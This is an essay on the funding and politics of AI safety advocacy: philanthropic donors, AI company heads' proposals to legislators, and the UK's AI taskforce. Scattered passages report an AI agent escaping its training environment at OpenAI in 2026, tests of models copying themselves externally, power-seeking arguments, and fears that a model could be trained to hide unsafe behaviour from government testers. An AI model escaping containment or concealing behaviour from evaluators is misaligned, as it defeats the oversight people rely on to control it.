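Most of FLI's wealth came from a 2021 donation by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum network. Promoters of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him large quantities of it, hoping for publicity, and he gave a large part to FLI. FLI sold its share for about $500 million. In remarks reposted by MEXC, Buterin recalled expecting it to raise at most $10 million to $25 million, because there were too few buyers for more.

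Little of this was still on FLI's own books by the time of the summit. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show net assets of $537 million at the start of 2022 and grants of $373 million that year. At the end of 2023, only $1.2 million remained. FLI still described the gift as an endowment and said that similar funds covered its 2025 deficit, so most of the money must have been held elsewhere. The annual report and the financial statements also differ on FLI's 2023 income, which was either about $625,000 or $4.9 million.

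### How the sums compare with industry lobbying

Leaving out ControlAI, the public figures for the main organisations come to roughly $21 million in 2023:

| Organisation | Work began | Known money in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | $6.4 million spent, besides its grants to others |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2016 | $3.9 million spent |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2020 | $0.8 million from FLI |
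| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | $5.9 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon Institute | 2022 | $4.2 million spent |

This total is approximate because it mixes spending with grants and because CLTR surely had other income. By comparison, Lazzaro reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2022. The nonprofits' total was less than a third of that, and it also paid for fellowships, computing and work outside the US.

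The comparison is less favourable to the nonprofits than it looks, because the companies' lobbyists also worked on competition law, privacy, tax and other issues. In 2022 few of them can have spent much time on catastrophic risks from AI. On that subject, the nonprofits may well have been the best-funded advocates in Washington and London when ChatGPT appeared.

Even so, trained people probably mattered more than the size of the budgets. Officials suddenly had to deal with a technical subject that few of them understood, and there were not many specialists to hire. Donors in the spring of 2023 could fund an advertising campaign within weeks, but they had no quick way to create specialists with five years' experience of AI policy. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that this was in many ways a moment "for which we have been preparing for years".

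Lennart Heim had little experience when he joined GovAI through a winter fellowship. He became a staff researcher and specialised in how AI could be regulated through access to computing hardware. Within two years policymakers were regularly asking for his advice, and he left to lead a team at RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government. GovAI took 24 people through its three-month fellowships in 2023, twice as many as the year before. Former fellows went to the UK's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of the industry.

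The Washington equivalent was larger. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, grew from two people in 2019 to more than 60, according to its *2023 Annual Report*. In 2023 its staff gave over 300 briefings and testified eight times. Its founder, Jason Matheny, went on to run RAND, and two of Horizon's leaders had worked at CSET. An official who consulted CSET, RAND and a Horizon fellow about AI could therefore hear from three people who had learned the subject in the same circle.

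The companies had even more experts, but those experts worked for firms with products to sell. The nonprofits could offer technical knowledge without an obvious commercial motive, which matters a lot to a minister who expects to be accused of giving in to industry.

Money still mattered, because donors had paid for the years of preparation. In its review of 2023, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy itself wrote that its early commitment to AI safety had contributed to greater awareness of the risks and "to early steps to reduce them". Because it claimed some credit for these results, it has little reason to object when critics hold it responsible for them.

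### The charge that donors bought influence

In October 2023, three weeks before the Bletchley summit, Politico accused a group "tied to leading AI firms", in Lazzaro's summary, of covertly shaping policy by paying the staff who worked on it. Critics feared that the fellows would keep Congress occupied with distant dangers while the companies escaped rules on present ones. Open Philanthropy did have ties to the firms. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

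Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, told the Washington Examiner that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder had an interest. He called this "a conflict of interest" on the part of the AI industry. That description fits the fellow from OpenAI better than it fits Horizon, whose main donors wanted more oversight of AI companies than the companies did. But donors can distort policy without a financial interest, since someone who sincerely believes that AI could end humanity has a strong motive to put like-minded people in offices that shape AI policy.

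Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their beliefs, and leaves fellows' work to the offices that host them. The record partly supports this. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios as a board member. He was chief technology officer in Donald Trump's first administration and became Trump's science adviser in 2025.

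But nonpartisanship does not address the critics' complaint, which was about the choice of subject, since a Republican and a Democrat can both work on the same one. The few donors who paid for specialists in catastrophic risk did not have to instruct the fellows to influence that choice, because nobody paid for a comparable number of specialists in discrimination or workers' rights.

Public disclosure counts more against the word "covertly" than against the charge as a whole. Open Philanthropy published its grants in a searchable database, and FLI publishes its tax return and describes its funding in the EU's lobbying register. This defence is weakest for the money that reached Horizon through intermediaries. Constituents also couldn't have looked up who was paying a fellow in their senator's office unless they knew the fellow existed.

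The third reply, that industry spent more, is true. That does not make the nonprofits' influence legitimate, but it does make them an odd first target for reform. A rule against privately paid staff in Congress would be fair if it covered every funder, but it would leave corporate lobbying largely unchanged.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the attention and money given to existential risk from AI require a correspondingly strong argument, and that Hinton's point that control is useful for almost any goal is not enough. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that establishing the danger requires showing that AI systems will want power enough to disempower humanity to get it.

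Thorstad's argument relies partly on evidence that chatbots have good moral sense, such as one that refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. That evidence looks weaker after the Hugging Face break-in, though nothing in that incident came close to disempowering humanity. The dispute matters here because the same funding can look like foresight if the risk is large and like capture if it is small. For example, a donor who had paid for pandemic experts in 2015 would have few critics now.

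### The charge in 2025 and 2026

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, renewed the accusation in November 2025. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". Roytburg reports that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, mainly Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

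In 2023, critics said the donors were helping AI companies avoid regulation. Sacks later accused them of the opposite, imposing regulation on those companies. He and the earlier critics agreed that the network was influential but disagreed about who benefited.

His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Nothing in the poll links that gap to philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction scenarios that the donors talk about. Messages about extinction also did badly in the 2025 survey, which would be surprising if the donors had spent $1 billion persuading Americans to fear it. Much of the money went to technical research, which persuades few voters.

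Open Philanthropy answered that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concerns. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan attack by the Bull Moose Project, makes larger claims against it. It counts $5.9 billion that a group of donors has already spent and $37.8 billion more that they have promised. The first sum includes all of Coefficient Giving's grants, even those for causes far from AI, such as malaria vaccines. The report also presents CAIS and FLI as fronts for these donors, although Open Philanthropy stopped funding CAIS in 2023 and FLI has relied mainly on Buterin's gift.

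By then both sides were raising money for elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, set up Public First to support candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026, more than FLI's total spending in 2023.

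## AI company heads who asked for oversight

The heads of the leading AI companies could reach governments without the help of donors. In 2023 Sam Altman ran OpenAI, Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei ran Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, ran Inflection AI, a newer company. They controlled the models that governments wanted to understand, knew the results of unpublished tests, and could get appointments with presidents and prime ministers. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Rishi Sunak at Downing Street in May. All four asked for some form of oversight, and critics quickly suspected that they wanted rules that would hurt their competitors.

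### Altman's licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had signed the pause letter, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records Altman's answer:

- a new agency that would license work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away;
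- safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to outside computers, which a model must pass before release;
- audits by independent experts.

Altman's example of self-copying came from the kind of test ARC Evals had run on GPT-4, so he was bringing specialists' ideas to an audience they could not have gathered themselves.

When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems a law should cover, Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used to train a model, though legislators would have to adjust it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for systems approaching artificial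 general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. OpenAI could therefore have gone on selling GPT-4 without a licence.

Several senators, including the chair, Richard Blumenthal, said Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which require a licence to build, and Altman agreed. When Montgomery argued that existing agencies could regulate particular uses of AI, Graham said he could not understand her objection. The law firm Pillsbury named Graham, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a new agency. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

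In Kingdon's terms, Altman had joined a problem, a proposal and a political motive in one morning. But his influence was greatest at the hearing, where senators could agree with him without committing to a bill. The proposed agency never reached a vote.

### An agency like the one for nuclear energy

Six days later, and a week before the extinction statement, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years, and that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful projects. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test compliance with safety standards,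 and restrict how developers deployed and secured their systems. It could detect large projects partly by tracking their use of computing power and electricity.

The international inspectorate OpenAI proposed would have had more power than its model, the IAEA, which leaves the licensing of nuclear plants to national regulators. Because it would also have needed a treaty, OpenAI proposed starting with voluntary steps by companies, followed by rules in individual countries. Governments adopted the voluntary step within months, but no state had given an international inspectorate such powers by December 2026.

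The post also suggested an agreement to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. But it described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies, and it excluded weaker models, including open-source ones, from the proposed controls.

Altman spent about a month taking this message to world capitals, where he spoke to sold-out crowds and met heads of government. Hassabis and Suleyman made more modest proposals in October. Hassabis told the *Guardian* that oversight could begin with a scientific panel like the one on climate change, and Suleyman suggested something similar in the *Financial Times* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Governments commissioned a report of this kind from Bengio in November. But Ursula von der Leyen had called for a panel in September, so the idea already had official backing when the two company heads supported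 it.

### Amodei on biological weapons

Amodei instead drew on knowledge that only his company and a few officials had. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he told the Senate subcommittee on 25 July that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help people misuse biology. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks, and that the models of 2023 could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

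He based the forecast on three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. The calculation supports his claim that models would improve quickly, but cannot show that they would acquire the missing biological knowledge.

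Senators could not check the study, because Amodei described it only in outline and offered details in private briefings. He said the officials he had already briefed found the results "disquieting". Secrecy was reasonable for a study of how to make weapons, but it meant senators had to trust a man whose company sold the technology. They largely did trust him, and TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI that could cause human* (2023) reported alarm among both Democrats and Republicans.

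Amodei deliberately focused on biological weapons. He had signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, and he told the senators that such risks were "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant to legislate on directly. He suggested starting with nearer dangers as practice. Governments already had departments, experts and budgets for biological weapons, and senators could worry about bioterrorism without having a view on whether AI would seek power.

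Amodei wanted compulsory tests during training and before release, and he wanted developers to withhold models that failed. He proposed that NIST, the US standards agency, oversee the testing. He also asked for strict cybersecurity at AI companies and tighter control of advanced chips. Although he was raising money to build AI faster, he admitted that the standards might slow AI development substantially and that "this may be a necessary outcome".

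In November the US announced an AI safety institute within NIST, though NIST was already working on AI standards and was an obvious place for it. The forecast has held up fairly well. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make such weapons.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The day after Amodei testified, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint industry body. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the body would support safety research, identify good practice, share information with governments, promote uses of AI such as cancer detection, and build a public library of tests. Members had to develop frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. The founders defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most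 advanced existing models", a definition that, read literally, no existing model could meet.

*Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be* (Confino, 2023) described the forum as perhaps the first true AI lobby. The announcement promised useful technical work, and in October the forum and several philanthropists set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. But the announcement gave the forum no power over a member that ignored good practice. It also did not mention licences or a new agency, and the founders disagreed about both. Microsoft had endorsed licensing in May, while Google had told the US Commerce Department that it preferred to spread oversight across existing agencies. Acting together, the companies could therefore promise only what the most reluctant of them would accept.

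### What OpenAI told Brussels

OpenAI had taken a narrower view of regulation in private. In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents obtained from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules. According to the documents, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. They were worried that the planned AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a label that brought strict duties on transparency, record-keeping and human oversight.

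In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company objected to an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they produced text or images a person could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description, and permission to update models for safety reasons without a long official assessment.

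The European Parliament's text of June 2023 omitted the amendment. It imposed a shorter list of duties on developers of "foundation models", a category that OpenAI said it supported. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." The documents do not show that OpenAI caused the change, since Microsoft and Google were lobbying for much the same thing. Some of the requests were also sensible, because a program that drafts job descriptions is less dangerous than one that rejects applicants.

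Altman was blunter in London in May 2023, when he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the law. He withdrew the threat within days. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the 2022 paper at policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's aims.

OpenAI's private and public positions did not strictly contradict each other, because in both Brussels and Washington it wanted light rules for existing products and heavy ones for future systems. That view is coherent if one believes that most of the danger will come from future systems, but it is also convenient for a company, which can make the same argument about every product it sells.

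### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accused the company heads of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. They argued that rules raise costs, which rich companies can bear but start-ups and developers of open models cannot. On this view, Altman and the others asked for rules to get rid of competitors.

The measures adopted in 2023 raised companies' costs very little. The White House commitments were voluntary, and companies also agreed voluntarily to let British officials test their models. The US executive order contained binding duties, but it mainly required reports from developers whose models exceeded a level of computing power that no known model had reached. EU negotiators agreed on heavier obligations in December, but these did not apply until 2025.

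Rich companies would plausibly cope better with costly rules. An audit costs a large developer a tiny share of its budget but might take much of a start-up's. *Frontier AI Regulation* had acknowledged this danger. However, Altman's threshold would have spared small companies unless they built very capable models, and the American and European texts also used thresholds.

The argument is hardest to dismiss for open models. Anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it, so the developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its users. A rule that required either would in effect ban publication, even for rich developers. Amodei had warned that criminals might repurpose powerful open models, and he wanted compulsory tests for every new model. But no measure adopted in 2023 stopped anyone from publishing an open model. Meta released its open model Llama 2 a week before Amodei testified and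 kept publishing successors.

The capture argument mostly fails as an account of what happened in 2023. It could still be right about companies' motives, since they may have attempted capture and failed. A better test of their motives is how they responded when a legislature proposed costly rules. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models, and said that Congress should set such rules. Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. A company hoping to burden its rivals should have welcomed both SB 1047 and the EU's high-risk label, but OpenAI resisted both. Its conduct better fits a different criticism, that it gained a reputation for responsibility by requesting strict future rules while opposing immediate ones.

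Defenders of the company heads point out that their warnings predated their products. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, and DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the company's sale to Google in 2014. These dates make it very unlikely that the company heads invented the danger for commercial reasons in 2023. They are weaker evidence of why the same people favoured one set of rules over another, since sincere belief and business interest can lead someone to support the same rules.

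The company heads also exposed their companies to scrutiny. OpenAI published ARC's findings, and Amodei told senators about a dangerous ability in his own company's models. Altman told Blumenthal's subcommittee that companies should bear clear responsibility for harm. The companies set the terms for most of this exposure, but critics could later quote the public statements against them.

### From licences to speed, and back to limits

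In May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from what he had said two years earlier. Models had become more capable since then, so by his own criteria the case for licences should have grown stronger. But the politics had changed more than the technology. Senators now talked mainly about beating China, and the Trump administration opposed new restrictions.

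Amodei's position changed less. In June 2025 he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the transparency standard he asked Congress for was weaker than the mandatory tests he had proposed in 2023. In November 2025 Suleyman, who had joined Microsoft in 2024, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence" that would stay under human control.

OpenAI changed direction again in 2026. In September, an AI agent escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was training it, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. On 21 September, it published proposals for international safety standards (Curi 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). According to Ruberry (2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*), it also wanted the US to lead a global coalition.

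Two days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Amodei also called for international cooperation there, but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that President Trump rejected a global approach. The company heads could still address the Security Council, but the US government was no longer receptive.

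On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further, proposing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI argued for shared rules on the grounds that its own pause had come "at a real competitive cost". FLI had made the same argument in 2023, when Altman declined to sign the pause letter.

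OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea the week before and published the company's scores, according to Constantin.

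The proposal revives the 2023 idea of capping the growth of capability, with a more definite measure but weaker enforcement. OpenAI had then imagined an international authority with inspectors. As Constantin points out, the new post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on a company that had just paused its own training, but there is some reason for doubt. Brockman had helped to fund the political committees that back candidates who favour light regulation, and an agreement among companies would not require those candidates to pass any laws.

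## The advisers who built the UK's AI taskforce

When Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei visited Downing Street in May 2023, Rishi Sunak wanted British officials to see their models before the public did. Two months earlier, his government had published a plan for AI that barely mentioned extreme risks. By November, the government had turned a £100 million programme for spreading AI through the economy into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent state body for testing advanced models. Ministers did this without passing a law, relying on a small group of advisers, chiefly two technology investors, Matt Clifford and Ian Hogarth, and a doctoral student, Nitarshan Rajkumar.

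### One sentence in the white paper

The UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) on 29 March, a week after the pause letter. The white paper, a formal statement of the government's plans, promised businesses light regulation. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, to the uses of AI in their own sectors. The government planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law. It thought specific action on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, would be "premature".

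Existential risk came up in one sentence, in a box about coordinating risk assessment. A central team would monitor "high impact but low probability" dangers, including those from artificial general intelligence. The government also raised the possibility of requiring developers to report models above a certain size. The US adopted a roughly similar rule in October.

Some people in government were already more worried than this. A former Downing Street adviser, one of the unconventional recruits of Boris Johnson's aide Dominic Cummings, wrote in The Spectator (2023) that researchers at technology companies had told the team they were much closer to superintelligent AI than the public knew, and that some of these researchers were frightened by their own systems. LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reported that Stuart Russell, who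 had advised Downing Street, complained in May that ministers preferred a light touch despite civil servants' warnings of an existential threat. Each is one person's account, and the first appeared days before the Bletchley summit, when it was flattering to claim such foresight. If they are roughly right, softening up had begun inside the government before 2023. Worried officials lacked a measure that ministers committed to light regulation could accept.

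### From adoption to testing

Ministers had already announced a Foundation Model Taskforce earlier in March, in an update of their security and foreign policy strategy. They funded it on 24 April. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for computing infrastructure and public-service procurement, with the first pilots due within six months. At that stage, the government hoped to build "sovereign" national capabilities and raise productivity.

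Safety was part of the plan from the start, at first as a way to encourage adoption. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that safe and reliable systems would give the public and businesses the trust they needed to adopt AI. By the autumn, safety meant finding out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

| Date in 2023 | Name | Main purpose according to the government |
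|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Foundation Model Taskforce | Build British capability and gain the benefits of the technology |
| 24 April | Foundation Model Taskforce | Bring safe and reliable models into public services and the economy |
| 18 June | Foundation Model Taskforce | Carry out safety research before the summit |
| 7 September | Frontier AI Taskforce | Evaluate risks from the most capable models |
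| 2 November | AI Safety Institute | Test new types of AI on a permanent basis |

The decisive change came between late April and mid-June. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, noted that officials had started telling journalists the government would take a harder line, as scientists issued warnings and people panicked about ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the Downing Street meeting and the statement on extinction all fell within those eight weeks, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which mattered most.

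Changing the purpose of an existing programme was much easier than creating a new one. The Treasury had already committed the money and the prime minister had announced it. Testing also needed no legislation, so Sunak could take extreme risks seriously without breaking the promise he had just made to business. In Kingdon's terms, the advisers coupled the scientists' warnings and the new techniques for testing models with a government that wanted to lead on AI without regulating it.

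Part of the original purpose remained. In September, the statement to MPs in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) still listed public-sector uses of AI among the taskforce's jobs.

### Who persuaded whom

Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people before they have started a company, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state funder of ambitious research. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI firms, according to TIME, and thought he could connect them with governments, which had protocols for communicating with one another but none for OpenAI or Anthropic. The April announcement said he would advise the taskforce until it had a chair, and he writes on his website that he led the taskforce's design.

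Rajkumar worked in the technology department as an adviser to Donelan, who had recruited him. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), which Hogarth wrote, the department had about 1,500 civil servants in June but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. That researcher was Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had interrupted a PhD to join in April. He had previously been a researcher at Mila, Bengio's institute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*.

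His start date is uncertain. When he left in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years in the civil service, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* says he had also advised the department's predecessor. If so, he was already in government when ChatGPT came out, which would make the taskforce look less improvised.

Hogarth was an outsider who had invested in more than 50 AI companies and co-written an annual report on the field since 2018. In mid-April he published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning that "God-like AI" might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) summarises his advice that companies should cooperate instead of racing, spend more on making AI safe, and accept some government oversight. He also predicted that it would probably take a catastrophe to alert governments to the danger.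 No catastrophe had occurred when the British government made him chair of the taskforce two months later. Ministers had probably settled on its new purpose by the time he started on 14 June, because they would hardly have chosen him after that essay if they still wanted mainly to spread the use of AI.

Ollie Ilott, who became the taskforce's director, had run Sunak's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. He knew how to get decisions and staff from Whitehall, which the investors and researchers did not. He helped build the taskforce, but no published evidence suggests that he argued for it before Sunak released him to run it.

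Petridou and colleagues' strict standard for policy entrepreneurs requires a solution, some risk and a team. The group that built the taskforce meets it more clearly than any one member does. Clifford and Rajkumar supplied much of the taskforce's design. Rajkumar risked a research career and Hogarth gave up valuable investments, while Clifford risked less. Hogarth, Rajkumar and Ilott recruited the staff.

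Donelan was closer to a sponsor. She hired Rajkumar and backed the recruitment of researchers, but she was on maternity leave from late April to July, when the taskforce changed direction, and Chloe Smith did her job. Sunak made the decisions, so the others had to persuade him, though he later worked to persuade the company heads and then other governments.

It is unclear how much persuading he needed. The official announcements don't show who first suggested turning the taskforce towards extreme risks, and most of the credit comes from within the group. Clifford said few people deserved more credit than Rajkumar for the growth of the state's AI expertise, and Hogarth praised him in similar terms. Both were in a position to know, but they were paying tribute to a departing colleague, so their praise is not neutral evidence.

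### A start-up inside a ministry

Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had secured COVID-19 vaccines for the UK under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist. This gave them a precedent for appointing an investor, having him report to the prime minister and promising him quick decisions. The comparison also suggested an emergency without anyone having to say how likely a catastrophe was. But the vaccine taskforce had been buying from companies that wanted a customer, whereas by the summer of 2023 the AI taskforce mainly wanted to inspect companies' products, which they were free to refuse.

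In TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), Hogarth called the taskforce's £100 million the largest sum any state had put into AI safety, but said that companies were spending $100 million on training a single model. He concluded that the government could not compete in building frontier models but could afford to study their risks.

The taskforce's direct line to the prime minister did more to get it attention than to exempt it from rules. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary. The department's top civil servant was still accountable for the taskforce's spending, under the usual Treasury controls, and ministers still answered to Parliament. The *First progress report* called the taskforce "a start-up inside government" but said it followed the same rules as everyone else.

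In September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, which made its new purpose official. Hogarth justified the work by arguing that the state needed its own capacity in AI. Without a neutral body to test models, he wrote, companies would be "marking their own homework". He quoted Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, as saying that nobody in government could get AI right, and used the remark to argue for hiring people who could.

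Three of the advisory board's first seven members came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Bengio and Paul Christiano of ARC provided expertise in AI. Clifford was vice-chair, and the seventh member was Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor. Between them, the scientists and officials could vouch for the taskforce among researchers and in Whitehall. The mixture also suited the way Hogarth now described the danger: his essay had been about superintelligence, but he told TIME that the taskforce would prioritise nearer-term risks, such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens.

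In the same month, the government closed another advisory board. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reports that the board's eight members had advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation on how public bodies already used algorithms, for example to predict welfare fraud. The government replied that the members had served fixed terms and that it would now consult a wider range of experts. Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair, thought talk of artificial general intelligence was "a misleading framing" because it did not help a government decide what to do now.

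Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The department had a total of three years when he arrived in June, and the taskforce had more than 50 by early September. *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) put the total at 150 in October, and *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) put it at 168 by January. If the last figure refers to the 23 technical researchers the institute had by then, they averaged about seven years each, which is a lot in a young field.

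This was a clever statistic for a new organisation because it rose quickly and drew attention to the quality of the staff while there were still very few. It did not measure whether the team could find a dangerous ability or get a company to act on it. The experience it counted also came from a fairly narrow circle. The first recruits had worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, CAIS and Russell's centre, CHAI. They understood the problem, and many already believed it was real.

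In July, one potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might find some good people but never anyone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined in February 2024. Hogarth, who took no salary, said that a community of researchers had been waiting for a chance at public service and would take a real pay cut for it.

### "Early or priority access"

Access to unreleased models mattered more to the taskforce than its budget. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of how Sunak obtained that access. After polite discussion of AI's economic benefits, he surprised his three visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He invited them to a summit in November, and each agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release.

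TIME reports, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that Sunak asked the company heads why they had signed a worrying declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This must be the statement on extinction, which CAIS published on 30 May, but the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) dates the meeting to 24 May, six days earlier.

Sunak may have heard about the statement in advance, since CAIS was privately collecting signatures from the companies. Or TIME's informants, who spoke about 20 months later, may have attached a later conversation to this meeting. They are unlikely to have confused it with a second small gathering of the same people. ACOBA's *Business appointment application* (2025), a letter from the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, says that Sunak met Anthropic only at this round table, apart from any contact at large events.

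The government's account, published on the day, shows that Sunak and the company heads discussed "existential threats". The statement was not yet public, so its publication cannot have been what first interested him in the subject. The account says that the companies would work closely with the taskforce, but it does not mention a summit or early access.

Sunak announced the deal on 12 June at a technology conference in London. The companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. His staff had negotiated that wording but did not yet know what it meant in practice. There were at least three possibilities. The companies could hand over a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that officials could examine its internal workings. They could put the model on secure government computers, where officials could safely ask it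 about nuclear secrets. Or they could let officials connect to a model on the companies' own servers, and perhaps watch everything the testers did.

Officials asked for the weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would invite requests from others, including undemocratic ones. The companies had also spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft. The government soon found it could run its tests through a chat interface and withdrew the request. Officials privately admitted they should never have made it.

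Both sides then had to deal with the risk of snooping. Some researchers feared that a company that saw the tests could train its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to log the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models and used substitutes. Irving explained that a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

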